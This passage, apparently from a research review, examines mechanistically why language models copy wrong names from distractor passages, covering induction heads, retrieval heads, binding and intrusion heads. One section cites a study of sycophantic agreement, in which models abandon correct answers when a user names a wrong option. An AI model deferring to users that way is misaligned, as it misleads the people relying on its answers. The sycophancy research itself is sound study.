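The classifier could also have learned to detect generated text, since a language model wrote distractors of all three types, while the supporting passages came from retrieval. Its results across question sets weakly support this. The F1 for detecting distractors of all types ranged from 0.77 to 0.96 in the five sets for which the researchers generated the entity-swapped passages themselves, and from 0.34 to 0.74 in the three that took these passages from earlier studies. The sets also differ in subject and passage length, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

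### How training could separate words from topic

These experiments show that models can unlearn much of the shortcut, at least for the kinds of passage used in training. They don't show whether the models had relied on shared words or a shared topic, because the training passages usually had both in common with the question. The same training could improve a model that had copied from matching text or one that had confused similar facts.

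Training on one kind of similarity and testing on the other would be more informative. Researchers could train a model to answer correctly from a gold passage accompanied by distractors that repeat the question's words but concern another subject, like the "Lighthouse at Port jigsaw", and then test it with the distractor "Tobias Renn designed the lighthouse at Port Averly in 1881." If surface copying caused the model's errors, it should now answer "Renn" much less often. If semantic confusion caused them, the training should help little, because none of the training examples would require telling two lighthouses apart.

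A second model would train on related distractors in different words, such as the sentence about plans for Port Averly's beacon. The two hypotheses would predict the opposite results for this model. For both models, the researchers would have to vary the position of the distractors and the names in them. They would also need the same writer for the gold passages and the distractors, so that the model couldn't succeed by recognising generated text.

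## Evidence from inside the model: copying, lookup and similarity

The experiments described so far changed a model's prompts or its training. Researchers can also switch off or alter single components of a model, which tests more directly whether the model gives a wrong name because it copies the name from beside words that match the question. This requires access to the model's weights, so most of this work uses open models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

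### Attention heads and induction heads

A language model processes a prompt in layers and keeps a vector for every token. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. A head computes a query vector **q** from the current token and a key vector **k**ⱼ from each token *j* up to that point. It then turns their products into weights that sum to 1:

αⱼ = exp(**q** · **k**ⱼ / √*d*) / Σᵢ exp(**q** · **k**ᵢ / √*d*)

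Here *d* is the length of these vectors. The head outputs Σⱼ αⱼ**v**ⱼ, the weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values **v**ⱼ. When αⱼ is large, the head "attends to" token *j*. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers can continue a repeated sequence:

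1. **Previous-token information.** A head in an earlier layer adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. In "designed by Tobias Renn", the vector for "Tobias" now also contains "by".
2. **Prefix matching.** In a later layer, the induction head attends to tokens whose recorded predecessor is the same as the current token. If the current token is "by", it attends to "Tobias".
3. **Copying.** The induction head raises the logit of the token it attends to. A logit is the score that the model converts into a probability.

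Induction heads follow the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B], which works for any two tokens. Researchers therefore use repeated sequences of random tokens to find these heads, because neither meaning nor memorised phrases can help the model predict the next token in such sequences.

### How a distractor could complete a half-written answer

Suppose a model is answering the question about Port Ellery in a full sentence and has written "The lighthouse at Port Ellery was designed by". A distractor passage in the prompt reads "The lighthouse at Port Averly was designed by Tobias Renn." The current token is "by", and the model's representation of "Tobias" includes the information that "by" came before it. An induction head uses this match to attend to "Tobias" and raise its logit, without comparing Port Averly with Port Ellery. If the model outputs "Tobias", the head can copy "Renn" in the same way. The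 gold passage, "Ines Calloway drew the plans for the Port Ellery light", doesn't contain "by", so the head finds no match there.

An induction head can copy the name only if the name comes after the matching words. In the original distractor, "Tobias Renn designed the lighthouse at Port Averly in 1881", the name comes first. An induction head that matched "designed" would copy "the", and one that matched "Port" would copy "Averly". Both versions contain five of the question's seven words, so they have the same question-context overlap (QCLO), although only one can lead an induction head to the name.

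Short answers are a bigger problem for this account. Many question-answering prompts end with "Answer:", and the model's first token is the start of the name. The passages don't contain "Answer:" followed by a name, so there is no matching prefix. The colon alone might match earlier colons if the prompt labels its passages with headings such as "Passage 1:" and "Passage 2:". An induction head would then favour the first word of each passage. The four passages about Port Ellery in the first section all begin with a person's name, so the head would support Calloway, Renn, Quill and Fenwick equally.

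To choose between them, the model has to use the question's subject (Port Ellery) or its relation (who designed what). Literal induction can't do that alone, but it could complete a name that another component has chosen, by supplying "Renn" after "Tobias".

Olsson and colleagues also propose a "fuzzy" version of the rule, in which the earlier token only has to be similar to the current one. A fuzzy head might connect "designed" with "drew the plans for". But such a head would match at least partly by meaning, so its errors would be hard to distinguish from semantic confusion. The evidence that induction heads do much fuzzy matching in large models was mostly correlational.

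### Removing induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested two larger models with few-shot prompts, which give worked examples before the question. They scored each head for prefix matching on sequences of 50 random tokens repeated four times, then disabled the top-scoring 1% or 3% by replacing each head's output with its average over unrelated text. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

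They also ran a more specific test that left the heads active but stopped them from attending to any token that directly followed an earlier token similar to the current one. For example, the final colon could not attend to the label that followed an earlier colon. If the heads matter because of induction, this should hurt performance about as much as disabling them.

In one task, the model had to recognise sequences that repeat a pair of letters, such as "Q A Q A". The table gives the model's accuracy with ten worked examples. Guessing would score 50%.

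| Change to the model | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% of induction heads disabled | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Induction attention blocked in the top 1% | 65.3% | 72.1% |
| Random 1% of heads disabled | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 3% of induction heads disabled | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Induction attention blocked in the top 3% | 58.7% | 61.2% |
| Random 3% of heads disabled | 79.7% | 84.1% |

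Disabling 1% of the heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 31.6 points, compared with 5.4 points for random heads. Blocking the attention pattern lowered accuracy nearly as much as disabling the heads in Llama, and more in InternLM2, which suggests that the heads' contribution comes from induction. The effect varied by task. In a task about pairs of words, Llama's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 96.2% with 1% of heads disabled, but to 69.4% with 3% disabled.

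The effect also appeared in ordinary language tasks. When Llama had to decide whether a sentence was subjective, disabling 1% of heads removed 63.8% of the benefit it got from the worked examples, while disabling random heads removed 11.8%.

Each of these prompts contains earlier colons followed by labels, which give induction heads a prefix to match. A retrieval prompt without worked examples lacks that prefix. If the prompt includes examples, "Answer:" will match the answers in those examples, not a name in a distractor. The study therefore shows that induction heads can strongly affect an answer when the prompt contains a matching prefix, but not that they cause wrong-entity answers.

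The word-pair tasks are more relevant to paraphrased distractors. In one task, pairs of a fruit followed by an animal shared a label, and the examples never used the same fruit as the question. Some heads still attended from the question's fruit to words that had followed other fruits. A matching category was enough to trigger this attention, so rewording a distractor might not prevent it. Crosbie and Shutova ran the blocking test only on artificial tasks, and they note that other mechanisms could contribute.

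### Checking whether a given head is an induction head

A method from sycophancy research could show whether an attention head that moves a model towards a wrong answer is an induction head. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly until the user named a wrong option, as in "I believe the answer is (B)". The user's statement resembles a one-sentence distractor that contains a candidate answer, though a model may defer to a user more than to a passage.

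To find the heads responsible, they ran each question with and without the opinion. They then took one head's output from the run without the opinion and put it into the run with it, a technique known as patching. The effect of a patch was

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

where Δ is the logit of the model's original answer minus that of the answer the user suggested. A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it restored the model's original preference. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a few heads carried the opinion to the end of the prompt several layers before the model retrieved an answer. Patching four of them cut the share of questions on which the model agreed with the user from 100% to 13.5%.

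The researchers then tested all 1,024 heads on sequences of 50 random tokens, each repeated once. The prefix-matching score was the head's average attention to the token that induction would predict. The copying score was the head's direct effect on that token's logit, compared with its effect on 512 random tokens. A head counted as an induction head if it was in the top 5% on both scores. Seven heads passed, compared with the two or three that would pass by chance if the scores were unrelated. None of the seven was among the ten heads that carried the opinion most strongly.

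All ten opinion heads had copying scores close to zero. This is weaker evidence against copying than it seems, because the score measures only a head's direct effect on the output, and these heads act through later layers. A head that passed a token's identity to a later head could also score zero.

A second experiment partly closes this gap. The user described the wrong option without using any of its words, for example calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". Eight of the ten strongest heads were the same as before, and in all three models tested, the description changed the answer more often than naming the option's letter did. The heads can therefore carry the opinion without a shared word. However, the experiment removed words shared between the opinion and the answer, whereas lexical overlap in a distractor concerns words shared with the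 question.

The same procedure would work for distractors. Researchers could run a question with and without the Port Averly passage, find the heads where patching removes the answer "Renn", and test whether those are induction heads.

### Retrieval heads

A model that answers "Ines Calloway" after "Answer:" has to start copying without a matching prefix. Heads that could do this appear in Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. The researchers hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long text on other subjects and asked about it. A head copied a token if the token it attended to most was in the needle and was also the token the model was writing. Its score for a needle was

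retrieval score = |*g* ∩ *k*| / |*k*|

where *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and *g* is the set of tokens the head copied. Only about 3% to 6% of heads had an average score above 0.1. When the researchers masked the 50 heads with the highest scores, every model's result on the needle test dropped below 50, while masking random heads did much less harm. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads reduced the F1 of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model by up to 23.1%.

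When a model extracted the wrong part of the text, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong section. When it invented an answer, they mostly attended to the first token of the prompt. If the same holds for retrieved passages, these heads should attend to the distractor when the model takes a wrong name from it, which could help distinguish that error from an invented name.

Correct answers also depend on these heads, so finding that a copying head produced "Tobias Renn" wouldn't support the surface-copying hypothesis. The model may have chosen the passage by its meaning and then copied the name. The retrieval score doesn't measure why the head attended to that passage, so it doesn't predict whether a paraphrased distractor would do less harm. The selection of heads may also favour literal matching. One needle recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park as "the best thing to do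 in San Francisco", and any natural question about it would repeat most of that phrase.

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) argues that a fixed list of retrieval heads misses changes from one generated token to the next. For wrong-entity answers, the important step is generating the first token of the name, and a score averaged over a whole sentence could miss a head that matters only at that step.

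*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, attended to distractor tokens far more when its answer was wrong than when it was right. This is a correlation, and hard questions could cause both the extra attention and the errors.

### Copying tokens and copying concepts

Induction heads that copy one token at a time can't easily explain how models translate a list of words, because a word and its translation may have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads, which they call concept induction heads, that copy whole words or names.

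Each prompt contained random tokens followed by a name of several tokens, then the same random tokens again. To find concept heads, the researchers measured how much each head's output, just before the name was due to reappear, raised the probability of the name's second token. A head that affects the second token this early probably carries the whole name. To find token heads, they used random tokens instead of names and measured the effect on the next token. The two rankings of heads had little overlap. Token heads attended to the next token, while concept heads attended to the end of the next word.

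When token heads were disabled in Llama-2-7B, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Disabling concept heads impaired translation and synonyms but not literal copying. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased text it was supposed to copy, turning "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" into "I have reread my comments on his lines". The difference between the two groups of heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

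"Tobias Renn" is probably several tokens long, so either token heads or concept heads could copy it. If only token heads produced wrong names, a paraphrased distractor should seldom mislead the model, because rewording breaks up the matching sequence. Concept heads, however, might copy the name even from a paraphrase.

That second prediction is uncertain, though. The test for concept heads repeated the preceding tokens exactly, so it shows that these heads carry meaning, but not that they use meaning to find the right place. The translation task is closer to a paraphrase, since the words before each item were also translations, but the heads could have used the order of the list instead.

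### Finding the entity that belongs to the question's subject

In a sentence such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", the verb can't show which clause answers the question "Who loves pie?" The model has to connect Ann with pie, which researchers call binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found three ways in which models retrieve the bound name:

- **Positional:** the model finds that pie is in the second clause and returns the name in that clause.
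- **Lexical:** it returns the name that it has bound to "pie".
- **Reflexive:** it uses a pointer to "Ann" itself, which an earlier step obtained from "pie".

"Lexical" here refers to the identity of the entity in the question, not to the proportion of shared words.

The researchers tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They replaced the vector of the prompt's last token with one from a different list, chosen so that each mechanism would produce a different answer. In lists of 20 clauses, position determined the answer near the beginning and the end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. The other two mechanisms had more influence there, and answers that none of the three predicted mostly came from clauses near the expected position.

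They then modelled the score of the entity in clause *i* as a weighted sum:

*Y*ᵢ = *w*_pos · N(*i*; *i*_P, σ²) + *w*_lex · 1[*i* = *i*_L] + *w*_ref · 1[*i* = *i*_R]

*i*_P, *i*_L and *i*_R are the positions of the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. N is a bell curve that spreads the positional signal over neighbouring clauses, and each bracket equals 1 when its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2B had a similarity of about 0.95 to the model's real output probabilities, where 1 means identical. A version that used only the exact position scored about 0.44.

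If models read retrieved passages in a similar way, some wrong names could come from a passage simply because it is next to the gold one. Paraphrasing that distractor without moving it would leave it just as harmful. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms depend on the subject of the question, so they might retrieve "Renn" if the model represents Port Averly much like Port Ellery, even if the rest of the sentence were changed.

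Word order could matter, however. Each token's vector contains information only about that token and earlier ones. In "Tobias Renn designed the lighthouse at Port Averly", the vector for "Renn" can't include the place, so the model can't use the lexical mechanism and has to rely on the other two. The paraphrase in the first section, "The plans for the Port Averly light are Tobias Renn's work of 1881", puts the place first, which makes the lexical mechanism possible. A difference in results between the two sentences might then come from their word order rather than the loss of shared words. "Tobias Renn drew plans for Port Averly's beacon in 1881" avoids this problem by keeping the original order.

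Real passages are less regular than these lists. Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences between the clauses, and the three mechanisms still explained the answers well at first. But as the filler grew towards 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise.

### Similarity in the middle layers

All these components work on vectors from earlier layers, so they may treat two facts as similar if those vectors are. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether the vectors reflect wording or meaning. Each test item had an anchor sentence *a*, a paraphrase *p*, and a distractor *x* that shared many words with the anchor but had a different meaning. A layer succeeded on an item if the anchor and the paraphrase were the closest pair:

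dist(*a*, *p*) < min{dist(*a*, *x*), dist(*p*, *x*)}

Random vectors would succeed a third of the time. The distractors in CounterFact, one of the two datasets, mostly change an entity, much as Port Averly replaces Port Ellery. Those in the other dataset, SugarCrepe++, also change attributes and relations.

The researchers tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models before and after instruction tuning. When they averaged all the token vectors in a sentence, success often dipped in the middle layers and recovered later. With only the last token's vector, success levelled off or rose slowly over the same layers. Similarity errors caused by shared words were therefore most common around the middle of the model. Instruction tuning helped mainly in the later layers, and errors on SugarCrepe++ remained common even there.

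A simple classifier trained to identify each token from its vector did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle. Sentences with shared words can thus have similar vectors even in layers where the individual words are hard to identify. The middle-layer vectors look more like an approximate representation of meaning than a store of text ready for copying.

Shared wording also affected what a model predicted. The researchers changed single facts with AlphaEdit, a method that edits a model's weights, and then tested prompts about other facts. The most likely next token changed for 56.6% of prompts worded like the prompt for the edited fact and for 49.3% of prompts worded differently.

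The distances are limited evidence about wrong names because they compare whole sentences, whereas an attention head compares tokens using its own query and key vectors. Rizwan and colleagues also didn't test whether a smaller distance makes a model choose the wrong passage.

### When shared words cause the confusion

These findings weaken the contrast between surface copying and semantic confusion. Suppose a middle layer represents the Port Averly sentence as closer to the question than the gold sentence is, because it shares more words with the question. A later head could use that similarity to choose the passage, and a retrieval head could then copy "Tobias Renn". The error would be a confusion between two facts, as in the semantic-confusion hypothesis, but shared words would have caused it.

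The paraphrase test would be misleading in this case. Rewording the distractor would move its vector away from the question's, and the model would answer "Renn" less often. Surface copying would cause the same drop, but here no head would have matched literal text. A drop after paraphrasing therefore shows that the wording matters, but not which mechanism is responsible. This finding would still be useful in practice, because counting shared words could flag risky prompts under either mechanism.

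We can treat choosing a passage and copying a name from it as separate steps. A model can choose the passage by wording or by meaning and copy the name exactly in either case, so only the first step distinguishes the two hypotheses. A mechanism that matches literal wording should also work on meaningless text, like the strings of question words that Jia and Liang used against small extractive models. Approximate similarity between vectors could contribute even there, so experiments on meaningless text would need to track the attention heads involved.

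### Circuit studies with irrelevant text

A circuit study traces a behaviour to particular components of a model. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a circuit study of retrieved distractors. Most of its experiments put a sentence before an unfinished statement such as "The capital of Germany is" and measured how the logit for "Berlin" changed.

One test separated induction from other copying by comparing sequences of the form A B … A with sequences of the form C B … A, which keep B in place but remove the matching cue before it. Without the cue, heads selected for copying kept 7% to 26% of their support for B, while induction heads kept at most 4%. Some copying therefore needs no matching prefix. Such copying could help a model begin a name after "Answer:", but it would also make names in other passages more likely, whether or not those passages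 shared wording with the question.

Another test looked at attention heads that attend to the answer when a passage states it. The researchers varied whether the text used the question's relation and whether it named an entity of the right type. A city's name attracted strong attention even in text that wasn't about capitals. These heads gave 19% to 27% of their attention to a correct answer in the expected kind of sentence, but only about 1% to unrelated filler. "Tobias Renn" might likewise attract attention because the question asks for a person, even if the passage shares few words with the question.

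Their opening example shows that matching words don't always weaken the correct answer. "The capital of France is Paris" contains all but one word of the unfinished statement about Germany, and raised the logit for "Berlin" by 1.8. The unrelated "Computers are useful" lowered it by 1.1, and the false "The capital of Germany is Munich" lowered it by 2.6. The sentence about France may work as an example of the task. The model probably already knew the German capital, though, and these figures don't show whether "Paris" gained more than "Berlin".

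The researchers also identified "intrusion heads", which contribute less to the correct answer when they attend to irrelevant text. Much of that loss came from the question contributing less, and little came from the irrelevant text counting against the correct answer. A distractor might therefore lower accuracy without supplying a name, as in the keyword test by Modarressi and colleagues, where the added sentence named no character.

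Kukreja and colleagues then tested more realistic prompts, adding unhelpful Wikipedia paragraphs to HotpotQA questions, which require two supporting passages. Stopping about ten intrusion heads from attending to the context recovered 48.5% of the lost accuracy. But they did not vary the wording of the added paragraphs separately, and they reported accuracy, not how many wrong names came from those paragraphs.

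*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies contextual entrainment, the tendency of a token to become more likely once it has appeared in the prompt. It looks for components that respond to factual distractors in general and others that depend on the relation in the sentence. Entrainment could raise the probability of "Renn" after any passage that mentions him. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the 20 strongest intrusion heads belonged to a published set of 36 entrainment heads, so the components that promote a distractor's name may differ from those that weaken the correct answer.

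### Interventions that would support surface copying

An intervention would be evidence for surface copying if it disabled literal matching, left the distractor's meaning and candidate answer intact, and reduced wrong-entity answers. The table lists four possible interventions for a distractor that ends "was designed by Tobias Renn".

| Intervention | Result that would support surface copying | Nearest experiment |
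|---|---|---|
| Disable induction heads, with random heads in the same layers as a control | Fewer "Renn" answers with the original distractor, but little change with a paraphrase | Crosbie and Shutova, on few-shot classification |
| Remove the record of "by" from the vector for "Tobias" | Fewer "Renn" answers, although the name is still readable | Kukreja and colleagues, who replaced the cue token in artificial sequences |
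| Patch heads between runs with the original and the paraphrased distractor | The heads that change the answer pass both tests for induction | Chen and colleagues, on users' opinions |
| Disable token heads and concept heads separately | Only the loss of token heads reduces "Renn" answers | Feucht and colleagues, on copying and translation |

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run any of these tests on retrieved distractors and counted the wrong-entity answers. Disabling attention heads could also make the model worse at reading the gold passage, so researchers would need to measure its accuracy with only that passage before and after disabling them.

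Researchers could run each test twice, once with a short answer after "Answer:" and once with a full-sentence answer. Literal induction needs a prefix to match, and only the full sentence provides one, so disabling induction heads should prevent more wrong names in that format. If it prevented equally many in both formats, those heads would probably be doing something other than literal induction.
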